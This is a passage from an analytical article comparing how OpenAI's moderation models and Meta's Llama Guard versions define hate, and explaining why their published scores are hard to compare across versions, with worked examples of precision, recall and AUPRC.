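| Harassment/threatening | 0.688 | 0.920 |
| Violence | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| Violence/graphic | 0.464 | 0.176 |

With a threshold of 0.8, this message would not have been flagged for hate or harassment under the old model, but would have been flagged for both under the new one. Its score for graphic violence fell by more than half. Because scores can move in different directions, adding a fixed amount to old scores won't make them comparable to new ones. The table also doesn't show how much of the change came from calibration, since the new model may have judged this message differently.

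OpenAI said that thresholds set on one model "should work very similarly" on later ones, now that scores have a fixed meaning. This applies to upgrades from the 2024 model, so it doesn't help developers who moved to that model from text-moderation-007. OpenAI's guide still warns that rules based on scores may need recalibration.

The warning is sensible even if OpenAI keeps its scores calibrated, because calibration depends on the mix of content. A score that is accurate for OpenAI's test data could be too high on a knitting forum, where almost nobody posts hate and many messages that look hateful are false alarms.

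### Why did OpenAI publish its definitions again in June 2026?

OpenAI's current definitions are in its information sheet of 2 June 2026. Hate still has to be based on one of eight characteristics: caste, disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race, religion or sexual orientation. Hateful content aimed at unprotected groups, such as chess players, is classed as harassment. The definition of hate/threatening uses the same list of characteristics.

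Nothing in the sheet was new. OpenAI cites its moderation guide as the source of the table, and it ran the sheet's tests when it released the model in September 2024. The sheet is therefore good evidence of what the definitions were in June 2026, but not that the model or the policy changed that month.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it issued the sheet twenty months after the model. It says the sheet is meant to inform developers, and the contents (training data, definitions, test results and guidance on use) are typical of the documentation companies publish with a model. OpenAI had not released a paper on this version, so it may have issued the sheet just to provide the missing documentation.

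The timing suggests another possible reason. On 4 June, two days later, OpenAI added moderation scores to its two main developer interfaces for generating text. Many more developers were about to see hate scores, and some would want to know what they meant. But the sheet doesn't mention the new feature, so the two may be unrelated. A legal obligation is also possible, but the sheet doesn't mention any law or regulator.

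The feature can change hate counts. A developer who requests a chatbot's reply can now get moderation results for both the user's message and the reply, where there may previously have been one result. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If a user asks for jokes about stupid Poles and the chatbot explains why it won't call Poles stupid, both messages could count as hate. A moderation check can also fail and return an error instead of scores, and a program that records the error as a zero will undercount hate.

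### How OpenAI switched and retired its models

OpenAI has switched models under existing names before. On 25 January 2024, it announced text-moderation-007 in *New embedding models and API updates* and pointed both text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable at it. Users who had chosen "stable" to avoid sudden changes got the new model at the same time as those who had chosen "latest". The announcement called it OpenAI's most robust moderation model to date but didn't describe any change to the hate categories.

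A developer can run into such an update without knowing it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Moderations endpoint result is not flagged True as expected*, a user complained that the endpoint didn't flag an input that the official documentation showed as flagged. Another user pointed out that OpenAI updates the endpoint regularly. An update is a likely explanation, though the documentation's sample could also have been wrong.

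OpenAI handled the move to omni-moderation differently. On 28 April 2025, it told developers that it would shut down text-moderation-007 and the two aliases, and it did so on 27 October. It recommended omni-moderation as the replacement but didn't redirect the old names to it. In February 2026, OpenAI still showed both aliases pointing to the deprecated 007. Software that used them should therefore have stopped working, which is inconvenient but leaves a clear break in the log. If OpenAI had redirected them, hate scores would have moved to a new scale without warning.

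The old names survived in places. OpenAI's API reference still listed text-moderation-latest in May 2026, about seven months after the shutdown.

It is less clear when developers who didn't name a model moved to the new one. The forum user who compared the scores found that a request without a model name gave the same results as text-moderation-stable, even though the API reference already listed omni-moderation as the default. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the later switch. The user also found that the illicit category had no value unless the request named the new model, so the first response with a real illicit score probably marks the change for these developers.

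Logs may also contain unfamiliar version names. In OpenAI's sample response from the launch, the model is called "omni-moderation-001". That name doesn't appear on OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page, where the only snapshot listed in May 2026 was omni-moderation-2024-09-26. It may have been a placeholder or an early name for the same model.

OpenAI plans to shut down its GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, but hasn't announced a date for its current moderation model, omni-moderation, which it built on GPT-4o. It could keep running omni-moderation after that date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. If omni-moderation counts as one, developers should have time to compare it with its replacement on the same messages, provided the replacement is available before omni-moderation shuts down.

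### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, two days after it shut down text-moderation-007, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, 120b and 20b. It built both on gpt-oss, its family of models that anyone can download. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. As of 7 August 2026, the *Changelog* listed no successor.

gpt-oss-safeguard has no official hate category to compare with the moderation endpoint's. Developers define hate in a policy they write themselves and give to the model along with the content, and the model checks whether the content violates that policy.

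A charity for older people could copy OpenAI's definition of hate and add age to its list of protected characteristics, so that "Pensioners are vermin" would count as hate instead of harassment. A news site could add an exemption for quoted speech, like the one in OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy. Users can't make either change to the definition the endpoint uses.

Llama Guard users can rewrite categories too, but the model keeps some of what it learned from Meta's labels. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to work from the policy it is given, though it presumably still has some idea of hate from its earlier training. That could matter when a policy is vague. For example, a policy that prohibits "hateful content" without defining it leaves most of the decision to the model.

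The developer also takes over tracking versions. OpenAI can't change or withdraw a copy of the weights that someone has already downloaded. But if a moderator adds age to the policy in March, hate flags may rise that month while the model's name in the log stays the same as in February. A developer who wants to compare the two months needs to save the full policy text with the results.

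## Where does the same sentence fall under each version?

The table below sorts nine test sentences into each version's categories. The placements are based on reading the written definitions, not on running the models. [GROUP] stands for a group defined by race or religion. A question mark means the definitions leave the placement unclear, and "none" means no category fits.

| Test sentence | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | OpenAI 2022 | OpenAI since harassment (2023) |
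|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to break your legs." | O1? | S2; S1? | S2; S1? | violence | harassment/threatening; violence? |
| "Kill all [GROUP]." | O1 | S1; S9? | S1; S10? | hate/threatening; violence | hate/threatening; harassment/threatening; violence? |
| "Kill all chess players." | O1 | S1 | S1 | violence | harassment/threatening; violence? |
| "[GROUP] are thieving scum." | O1 | S9 | S10 | hate | hate; harassment? |
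| "[GROUP] shouldn't be allowed to vote." | O1 | S9? | S10? | hate? | hate? |
| "You're a [CASTE SLUR]." | O1? | S9 | S10 | hate | hate; harassment |
| "People with [SERIOUS DISEASE] are filth." | O1? | S9 | S10 | hate? | harassment; hate? |
| "Old people are a waste of food." | O1? | none | none | none | harassment |
| "The minister called them [SLUR]. He should resign." | O1? | none? | none? | none | none? |

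The Llama Guard columns follow the definitions in Meta's paper and model cards, and treat each sentence as a chatbot's response. The 2022 column follows OpenAI's public definitions, and uses the paper by Markov and colleagues where those are incomplete. A sentence labeled hate/threatening or harassment/threatening also counts as hate or harassment, respectively.

Only "[GROUP] are thieving scum" has a certain place in the hate category of every version. These are the words that decide each case:

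| Sentence about | Meta's wording | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking someone's legs | Llama Guard 1: "encourage", with no mention of threats. Later: "threats, intimidation" | 2022: "threats or support for violence". Now: "any target" |
| Killing a protected group | Llama Guard 1: "encourage". Later: "genocide", "hate-motivated violent crimes" | "violence or serious harm towards the targeted group" |
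| Killing chess players | Llama Guard 1: "encourage". Later: "murder" | 2022: "promotes or glorifies violence". Now: "chess players" |
| Thieving scum | Llama Guard 1: "hateful sentiments". Later: "demean" | 2022: "derogatory stereotypes". Now: "promotes hate" |
| Voting | Llama Guard 1: "advocate discrimination". Later: only "demean or dehumanize" | "promotes hate" |
| Caste | Llama Guard 1: "slurs", and "ex:" before a list without caste. Later: "caste" | "caste" |
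| Serious disease | Llama Guard 1: "ex:". Later: "serious disease" | "disability status"; now also "any target" |
| Old people | Llama Guard 1: "ex:". Later: a closed list without age | A closed list without age; now also "any target" |
| The minister's slur | Llama Guard 1: "contain slurs". Later: "demean" | 2022: an exemption for quotation. Now: "expresses, incites, or promotes" |

The last OpenAI column has question marks beside violence because OpenAI also changed its violence category. In 2022, the category covered content that "promotes or glorifies violence". It now covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". "Kill all chess players" promotes violence but doesn't obviously depict it.

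### The three hardest sentences

The sentence about voting is hard to classify because the answer depends on which group it names. "Women shouldn't be allowed to vote" treats women as lesser citizens, so a labeller could easily call it demeaning. "Foreign nationals shouldn't be allowed to vote" matches the rule for national elections in most countries. Yet OpenAI's list includes nationality and Meta's includes national origin, so neither list separates the two sentences.

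Llama Guard 1 covered the sentence as advocacy of discrimination, but later versions cover it only if it demeans or dehumanizes someone. Adding "because they're too stupid" would clearly make it demeaning. Without a stated reason, one labeller might read the sentence as an insult and another as a political opinion.

The Elections category in Llama Guard 3 and 4 covers only false information, so it includes "[GROUP] can't vote" if that's false, but not "[GROUP] shouldn't be allowed to vote", which is an opinion. OpenAI has no elections category, and a sentence about voting rights is hardly "harassing language", so the opinion could pass unflagged if a labeller decides it isn't hate.

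The insult about serious disease is easy to classify under Meta's later versions, which list both disability and serious disease, so a labeller doesn't have to decide which category schizophrenia belongs to. That choice matters under OpenAI's definition, which lists disability but not serious disease. Discrimination law in some countries treats HIV as a disability, but a labeller may not know that or may not think it relevant.

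If the disease counts as a disability, the insult is hate in every OpenAI version. Otherwise, the insult had no category in 2022 and has been harassment since OpenAI added that category. Two careful annotators could therefore put the same insult in different categories.

For the quoted slur, the question is whether repeating the minister's hateful word is itself a violation. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy exempts a quotation made "in order to provide commentary", and this one qualifies because "He should resign" is commentary. If a reporter wrote only "The minister called them [SLUR]", the exemption might not apply, even though the reporter doesn't endorse the word either.

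Meta's later definitions and OpenAI's current one have no rule on quotation. A sensible labeller would probably say that the minister demeaned people and the critic didn't. There is some evidence that OpenAI's early training data taught this kind of distinction. Markov and colleagues include a training example, labelled not hateful, which is a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail. But that example mentions a threat without repeating a slur, and a model that relies on slurs to detect hate could still flag the critic.

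### How OpenAI labelled similar sentences

OpenAI's published test set from 2022 is a partial check on these readings. In the copy on Hugging Face's *openai moderation api evaluation* page, a call to stab disabled people is labeled hate, hate/threatening and violence, which matches the table's placement of "Kill all [GROUP]".

Other labels go beyond the public definition. A threat to kill a trans person has the same three labels, although gender identity isn't on OpenAI's list. The annotators probably treated it as part of gender. A remark that more southerners need killing also has all three labels. Being from the south isn't on the list either, though an annotator may have counted it as ethnicity or nationality.

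Under the public 2022 definition, "Kill all chess players" is violence and not hate. That placement is not certain, though, because annotators who counted southerners as a protected group might have counted other groups as well.

In the test set, a message telling someone that the world would be better off without immigrants like them is labeled as both hate and harassment. OpenAI's annotators were therefore applying the two labels together before the endpoint returned a harassment category.

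### Which characteristics does each developer list?

| Characteristic | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 | OpenAI, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Color | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ethnicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality or national origin | National origin | National origin | Nationality |
| Religion | Religion | Religious affiliation | Religion |
| Caste | No | Yes | Yes |
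| Disability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender or sex | Gender | Sex | Gender |
| Gender identity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious disease | No | Yes | No |
| Age | No | No | No |
| Status of the list | Examples | Complete | Complete |

A "No" in the Llama Guard 1 column means only that Meta didn't give the characteristic as an example. In the other columns, it means the characteristic doesn't count unless another entry covers it.

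Only Meta lists gender identity, and only Meta's later versions list serious disease. OpenAI's gap is probably smaller for gender identity, because "gender" can cover it and OpenAI's annotators seem to have read it that way. OpenAI's "disability status" covers some serious diseases but may not cover all of them. Meta is also the only one to list color, though it's hard to think of abuse based on skin color that wouldn't also count as racial or ethnic.

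A person's national origin can differ from their nationality. If a German citizen's parents came from Turkey, abuse about Turks concerns that person's national origin but may not concern their nationality. OpenAI's list still covers such abuse under ethnicity, so the difference should rarely change a label.

Neither developer lists age in its definition of hate, but OpenAI's harassment category covers abuse of old people. Meta's taxonomies from Llama Guard 2 onwards have no general harassment category and include threats, intimidation and sexual harassment only as crimes. "Old people are a waste of food" therefore violates nothing on those model cards.

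### Which categories can be converted?

| From | To | Type of mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, S9 | Llama Guard 3 and 4, S10 | One-to-one |
| OpenAI hate, 2022 | OpenAI hate, now | One-to-one |
| OpenAI hate/threatening, 2022 | OpenAI hate/threatening, now | One-to-one |
| Llama Guard 1, O1 | Llama Guard 2 | One-to-many: S1, S2, S9 or none |
| Llama Guard 1, O1 | OpenAI, now | One-to-many: violence, either hate category or either harassment category |
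| OpenAI hate/threatening | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | One-to-many: S1, S2, S10 |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4, S10 | OpenAI, now | One-to-many: hate, hate/threatening or, for some diseases, only harassment |
| OpenAI harassment | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Impossible as a category; a few items fit S2, S3 or S10 |

The one-to-one mappings hold only for the definitions. An analyst can use a one-to-many mapping to list the categories where an old flag might belong, but can't determine from the mapping alone which of them apply.

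*AEGIS* (2024), the paper behind NVIDIA's classifier, acknowledges that broad categories such as O1 may be easier to predict, but argues that separating violence from hate is valuable to customers.

Adding Llama Guard 2's S1 and S9 flags together would not accurately reproduce Llama Guard 1's O1 count. The total would include kidnapping, which Llama Guard 1 placed under Criminal Planning, and would count a message with both flags twice. It would also miss abuse of old people, which O1's open-ended list might have covered.

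Leaving aside violence, OpenAI's hate category is the closest match to S10. "[GROUP] are thieving scum" falls under both. The sentence about voting might fall only under OpenAI's, because a labeller could find that it promotes hate without demeaning anyone.

### What published crosswalks do with hate

Along with OpenAI's first model, Markov and colleagues published an early mapping between its categories and the labels in other people's datasets, so that they could test the model on that data. One dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, labels "insult" and "identity hate" separately. They matched identity hate to OpenAI's hate score, and insult to the higher of the harassment and hate scores, since an insult can be either. They still marked the insult result for their own model as an exact match, which seems generous.

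Inan and colleagues decided against this method when they tested Llama Guard 1. They argue that the choice of matching category is subjective, because some categories have no counterpart and others have several plausible ones. They add that two policies with perfectly matching categories could still set different bars for a violation. For example, two developers could both file the sentence about voting under hate but disagree about whether it is bad enough to flag.

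Later benchmarks have mostly mapped the categories despite these difficulties. *Lost in Localization* (2025) introduces a multilingual benchmark called RabakBench and maps the categories of 11 classifiers to a taxonomy with two levels of hate and a separate category for insults. It maps OpenAI's hate category and Llama Guard's S10 to both levels of hate. OpenAI's hate/threatening category maps to the second level of hate and to violence, and its harassment category maps to insults.

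That reading is reasonable, but it can penalise a classifier for following its own definition. Suppose Llama Guard 4 assigns S10 to an insult about a serious disease, while OpenAI's model flags it only as harassment. Both may be right under their own definitions. The crosswalk converts S10 to hate and harassment to insult, so if the benchmark has only one of those labels, one classifier is marked wrong.

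*LionGuard 2* (2025) makes the same choices for hate in its mappings of seven classifiers. It also uses RabakBench as a test set, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that other researchers would choose the same way.

*Aegis2.0* (2025) maps OpenAI's 2022 labels more loosely, to a set of categories that count as acceptable answers:

| OpenAI label | RabakBench | Aegis2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate, levels 1 and 2 | Hate/Identity Hate; Profanity |
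| Hate/threatening | Hate, level 2, plus Violence | Hate/Identity Hate; Threat |
| Harassment | Insults | Harassment; Profanity |

Accepting several answers for one sentence makes the comparison more lenient, perhaps too lenient. A model that labeled "[GROUP] are thieving scum" as profanity would apparently get credit even though it missed the hate. For "Kill all [GROUP]", RabakBench's crosswalk adds violence, while Aegis2.0's adds threat. Violence seems the better choice, because the sentence urges other people to kill rather than announcing what the speaker will do.

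*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, converts other datasets to the MLCommons taxonomy, which Meta drew on for Llama Guard 2. It maps one dataset's "Insult" and "Unfairness And Discrimination" categories to hate. The sentence about voting would count as hate if it were labelled "Unfairness And Discrimination". Mapping "Insult" to hate goes well beyond Meta's definition, because "You're a worthless idiot" is an insult but doesn't demean anyone for a protected characteristic. A classifier that followed S10 exactly would appear to miss hate when it didn't flag such insults.

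Summaries of the definitions can also introduce errors. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) lists the categories of 17 safety taxonomies side by side. Its entry for OpenAI's hate category shortens the eight characteristics to "race, gender, ethnicity, etc.", which makes a closed list look open. Its entry for S10 omits Meta's list. The paper compares the taxonomies for a different purpose, so the abbreviations may do no harm there. But anyone who used its table to classify the insult about old people could wrongly conclude that both developers count it as hate.

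OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy from the user. RabakBench gave it the benchmark's own taxonomy as the policy, so its answers were already in the benchmark's categories and needed no mapping.

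## Can published hate scores be compared across versions?

Published hate scores mostly can't be compared across versions, because Meta and OpenAI usually changed the test, the category or the metric at the same time as the model. The table lists the main hate scores that Markov and colleagues, Inan and colleagues, Meta and OpenAI have published. The score for Llama Guard 3 comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

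| Model | Category | Score | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Hate | AUPRC 0.797 | Public data |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Hate/threatening | AUPRC 0.727 | Public data |
| Llama Guard 1 | Violence & Hate | AUPRC 0.857 (prompts), 0.835 (responses) | Meta's first test set |
| Llama Guard 2 | Hate | False negative rate 0.190 | Meta's second test set |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Hate | 82% fewer hateful responses | Responses from Llama 3 405B |
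| OpenAI, 2024 | Hate | AUPRC 0.790 | Public data |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Hate/threatening | AUPRC 0.711 | Public data |

### Precision, recall and AUPRC

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are hateful. It flags 125 messages, and 80 of those are hateful. Its recall, the share of hateful messages it catches, is 80%, so its false negative rate is 20%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are hateful, is 80 of 125, or 64%. It also flags 45 of the 900 messages that are not hateful, a false positive rate of 5%.

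If the same classifier runs on a platform where only one message in fifty is hateful, it still catches 80% of the hate and flags 5% of the harmless messages. But its precision falls to about 25%, because there is less hate to catch and more harmless content to flag by mistake.

| Share of messages that are hateful | Hateful messages caught per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
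| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 0.38 |
| 0.17% | 1.4 | 50 | 3% | 0.05 |

The last row uses the rate at which OpenAI's annotators found hate in random samples of its traffic in 2022. The classifier is equally good in all three rows.

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how common hate is, but they depend on the threshold and on how difficult the messages are. In Meta's tests for the Llama Guard 2 model card, OpenAI's moderation endpoint had a false positive rate of 3.0% on Meta's own test set and 15.6% on OpenAI's 2022 dataset. OpenAI's dataset includes many harmless texts about injuries and eating disorders, which a classifier can easily mistake for self-harm.

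AUPRC doesn't require a threshold. Researchers rank the messages from highest score to lowest and, at each hateful message, calculate the precision up to that point. The average of those precisions is effectively the AUPRC. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of messages that are hateful.

Suppose a test set has three hateful messages, and a classifier ranks them first, second and fifth. The precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which average 0.87. If the set had ten times as many harmless messages of the same kinds, 20 of them instead of two would rank above the third hateful message, which would drop to 23rd place. The average would fall to 0.71, although the classifier would give each original message the same score as before.

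The share of harmful examples in each test set helps explain one of Llama Guard 1's weaker results. The model scored an AUPRC of 0.945 on Meta's prompts, about 48% of which were unsafe, but only 0.626 on a dataset of real chatbot conversations. According to LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), 7.18% of those conversations are toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's precision on Meta's prompts was 88%. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same on data that was 7.18% harmful, its precision would be about 38%. The two datasets also define harm differently, so prevalence probably explains only part of the gap.

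### What counts as a negative?

A test for hate also needs examples that aren't hate, and Inan and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. In one-versus-all scoring, everything outside the category counts as a negative example, including requests for bomb recipes. In one-versus-benign scoring, researchers drop other harmful content and use only harmless items as negatives.

A test set might contain 100 hateful messages, 400 that are harmful in other ways and 500 that are harmless. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of the hateful messages as hate, along with 40 of the otherwise harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 62% under one-versus-all and 89% under one-versus-benign, which leaves out the otherwise harmful messages. A developer who switched from the first method to the second between versions could report a 27-point gain in precision without changing the model.

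One-versus-benign scoring also makes the category more common in the test, which tends to raise the AUPRC. Violence & Hate made up 12.5% of Meta's labelled prompts, but it makes up 19.5% once the other harm categories are removed. Inan and colleagues used this method only for the other companies' tools, and they acknowledge that it can produce optimistic results.

Overall scores are also hard to compare across versions. Inan and colleagues used the highest category score as the overall score for tools that score each category separately. Adding a category can raise that maximum but never lower it, so OpenAI's move from seven categories to thirteen could by itself change its overall results.

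### How much better was Llama Guard 2 than Llama Guard 1?

On its own test set, Llama Guard 1 had an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. On Llama Guard 2's test set, its AUPRC was 0.854, compared with 0.974 for Llama Guard 2. The gap in F1 was wider, with 0.665 for Llama Guard 1 and 0.915 for Llama Guard 2. Meta attributes the older model's lower score to the increase from six categories to eleven.

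Meta doesn't publish overall recall for this test, but its F1 scores and false positive rates imply that Llama Guard 1 caught only 50% to 54% of the unsafe items. It had caught 87% of the unsafe responses in its own test. Its false positive rate on the new test was 2.7%, lower than Llama Guard 2's 4.0%. So its problem was missed content, as one would expect from a model that was never trained to flag privacy or copyright violations.

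Meta ran several other classifiers on both test sets. The F1 scores below are for responses in the first test, and probably in the second too.

| Classifier | Llama Guard 1's test | Llama Guard 2's test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.884 | 0.665 | −0.219 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.478 | 0.347 | −0.131 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 0.644 | 0.519 | −0.125 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.373 | 0.265 | −0.108 |
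| GPT-4 | 0.801 | 0.796 | −0.005 |

GPT-4's score barely moved, while the scores of the companies' moderation tools all fell. The tools have fixed categories, but GPT-4 is a general-purpose model that can work from whatever categories are in its prompt. This suggests that the second test wasn't much harder for a model given the rules, which supports Meta's account. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Meta may have used a different version of GPT-4 or a different prompt the second time.

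If the two tests were about equally hard, it is fairer to compare each Llama Guard's score on its own test. Llama Guard 1 had an F1 of 0.884 and Llama Guard 2 had 0.915. That gain of 0.031 is about an eighth of the published lead of 0.250. The AUPRC lead shrinks similarly, from 0.120 to 0.021. These smaller gains somewhat understate Llama Guard 2's improvement, since it scored slightly higher while covering nearly twice as many categories.

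The threshold also exaggerates the gap in F1. Meta used 0.5 for both models, which was probably a poor choice for Llama Guard 1 on unfamiliar categories. Llama Guard 1's AUPRC of 0.854 means that some threshold must give it an F1 of at least 0.70, and the best threshold probably gives a higher F1.

Data that neither model was built around would be a better test, and Meta reports results on public datasets. On BeaverTails, a set of labelled questions and answers, F1 rose from 0.599 to 0.736. But BeaverTails counts more content as unsafe than Llama Guard 2's policy does, so a model can raise its F1 there just by flagging more, and the false positive rate did rise from 3.5% to 5.9%.

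Llama Guard's F1 on OpenAI's 2022 dataset apparently rose from 0.737 to 0.807, but the first figure may be a mistake. Meta gives Llama Guard 1 an F1 of 0.737 and a false positive rate of 0.079 on this dataset, and the same two figures on XSTest, which checks whether models overreact to harmless requests that sound dangerous. No other model in the table has matching results in two columns. The caption also describes the data as Meta's internal test set, although the columns name public datasets, so both the caption and the figures may be copying errors. If the figures belong to XSTest, Llama Guard 1's F1 on OpenAI's dataset is missing and the gain of 0.070 is meaningless.

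Llama Guard 2 was probably the better classifier, but by much less than 25 points of F1. These figures cover all categories together, so they don't show whether it got better at detecting hate.

### Why 0.190 and 0.857 don't belong side by side

Llama Guard 2 had a false negative rate of 0.190 for hate, meaning it caught 81% of hateful responses. Comparing that with Llama Guard 1's score of 0.857 for violence and hate doesn't show that hate detection got slightly worse. Llama Guard 1's score is an AUPRC, which covers every threshold and depends on how common the category is, while a false negative rate describes a single threshold and isn't affected by prevalence.

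Llama Guard 1's 76% recall on responses in the merged category is more comparable, but Llama Guard 2's apparent five-point improvement is still misleading because the 76% includes violence. Llama Guard 2 missed 19% of hate but only 4.2% of violent crimes. If the two were equally common in Meta's data, a merged category would have had a false negative rate of 11.6%. Splitting it would then raise the published rate for "hate" to 19% with no change in the model.

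The two tests also have different rules for what counts as a miss. For Llama Guard 1, the researchers put only the merged category in the prompt, so the model had to judge only that category. For Llama Guard 2, Meta counted a hateful response as caught if the model called it unsafe for any reason. Suppose the model gives 70 of 100 hateful responses the hate code, labels 11 only as violent crimes and calls 19 safe. Meta's rule gives a false negative rate of 19%, but a rule that requires the right category gives 30%. Meta doesn't say how often the model chose the wrong category, so the rate under the stricter rule could be 19% or higher.

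Meta also reports a false positive rate of 0.5% for hate. The rates for all eleven categories add up to 4.2%, close to the overall rate of 4.0%, so they are probably the shares of safe responses that the model wrongly flagged under each code. If 0.17% of messages are hateful, a model with this rate and 81% recall would correctly flag about 138 of every 100,000 messages as hate and wrongly flag about 500, so fewer than a quarter of its hate flags would be correct.

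Comparing scores within the same table is safer. Llama Guard 2 missed hate about four and a half times as often as violent crimes, under the same rule and on the same test set. Its false negative rates were even higher for sexual content (22.9%) and self-harm (27.7%).

### Are there hate scores for Llama Guard 3 and 4?

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 8B, on Microsoft's site, has no separate score for hate. The published comparison of Llama Guard 4 with its predecessor also combines all categories.

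The closest thing to a hate score for Llama Guard 3 is the 82% reduction in hateful responses reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. When a classifier checks only responses, this reduction is roughly its recall on the hateful responses that one chatbot produced. If the sample had only eleven hateful responses, as the percentages suggest, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 98%, so its closeness to Llama Guard 2's 81% is weak evidence that the two versions perform alike.

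The overall scores repeat the pattern from the previous upgrade. On Llama Guard 3's English test, Llama Guard 2's F1 was 0.877, down from 0.915 on its own test, and its AUPRC was 0.927, down from 0.974. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939 and an AUPRC of 0.985. GPT-4's F1 stayed at 0.805. Llama Guard 3's F1 lead over Llama Guard 2 is 0.062 when both are scored on Llama Guard 3's test, but 0.024 when each is scored on its own.

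New categories can't fully explain Llama Guard 2's decline this time. They should mainly make the model miss harmful content, but its false positive rate rose from 4.0% to 8.1%. Meta probably changed the harmless test items too, perhaps by adding prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, as it did with the training data.

The next change of test was much larger. According to Hugging Face, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 61% in English, eight points above Llama Guard 3. That puts Llama Guard 3 at 53%, although it had scored 94% on Meta's earlier test. Someone who compared only the headline figures, 94% for Llama Guard 3 and 61% for Llama Guard 4, would wrongly conclude that the newer model was much worse.

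Part of the fall in Llama Guard 3's F1 comes from the later test having a smaller share of unsafe responses. The published rates imply that the share was about 43% in the earlier test and about 15% in the later one. With the same recall and false positive rate, this change alone would have lowered F1 from 0.94 to about 0.86. The rest of the fall must come from harder items or different labels.

### Did OpenAI's hate detection stand still?

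OpenAI's scores look easier to compare because they use the same metric and, apparently, the same data. Markov and colleagues reported the 2022 model's results on public data, and OpenAI reported the 2024 model's results in its June 2026 information sheet. Eight categories appear in both sets of results.

| Category | 2022 model, AUPRC | 2024 model, AUPRC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 | −0.007 |
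| Hate/threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 | −0.016 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 | +0.213 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 | +0.138 |
| Violence/graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 | +0.216 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 | +0.034 |
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 | −0.020 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.764 | 0.872 | +0.108 |

The two columns may not come from the same test. If they do, OpenAI got no better at ranking hate when it replaced a small GPT model with one based on GPT-4o, while its harassment score rose by a third.

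Both documents say, in nearly the same words, that the test set contains "only samples from public data", and both cite the same GitHub repository, OpenAI's *moderation-api-release* (2022). A copy of the repository's page shows a single test set of 1,680 texts with eight labels. According to a copy from January 2025, OpenAI had last changed the repository on 9 August 2022. An undated file list shows one data file, OpenAI's licence and a readme.

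The repository has no labels for five of the thirteen categories in the June 2026 table: harassment/threatening, illicit, illicit/violent, self-harm/intent and self-harm/instructions. OpenAI used labels for those five in its September 2024 tests, but they were still missing from the repository about four months later.

OpenAI might have kept the eight old labels and added five new ones to the same texts, relabelled everything under its current definitions, or used a different set of public texts and cited the old repository out of habit. The published material doesn't show which happened, or how many texts in the newer test were hateful.

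Whether OpenAI relabelled the texts matters most for harassment. In 2022, OpenAI defined harassment as content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", or that makes harassment more likely. The current definition covers harassing language towards any target. If OpenAI relabelled the texts, many insults to groups could have become harassment, which would make the category more common and raise the score. For example, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, precision is 46% when 5% of the texts are positive and 80% when 20% are. The model may well have improved too, but it is unknown by how much.

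Hate is less exposed to this problem because its written definition hardly changed. If the two hate scores come from the same texts and labels, they are best read as showing flat performance. Neither table has error margins, and a difference of 0.007 is too small to show that the newer model got worse.

A flat score on this test would also be consistent with OpenAI's claim of large gains in other languages. Only about 4% of the 2022 test texts weren't in English, so a model could get far better at detecting hate in Telugu or Bengali without changing this score. Mistakes in the labels could also hold the score down, because a model loses points for a correct answer when the label is wrong.

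The 2022 model's hate score depended heavily on the test. Its AUPRC for hate was 0.647 on TweetEval, a benchmark of Twitter posts, and 0.905 on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. That difference of 0.258 is much larger than the 0.007 between 0.797 and 0.790.

Those outside datasets would have allowed a better comparison, because other people labelled them and OpenAI's changes of definition couldn't affect the labels. In the June 2026 sheet, OpenAI says it compared the current model with Perspective on TweetEval, Stormfront and two other datasets, but it doesn't include the results. Much of that passage closely follows the 2022 paper, so OpenAI may never have repeated the tests. If it did, publishing two more hate scores would do much to show whether the model improved.

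### What happens when other classifiers take the 2022 test?

Researchers still use OpenAI's 2022 dataset to test new systems. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (September 2026) uses all of it. The dataset is free, covers several kinds of harm and was labeled by annotators with detailed instructions. But a good score on it shows agreement with OpenAI's 2022 policy, which may differ from the policy a classifier is supposed to follow.

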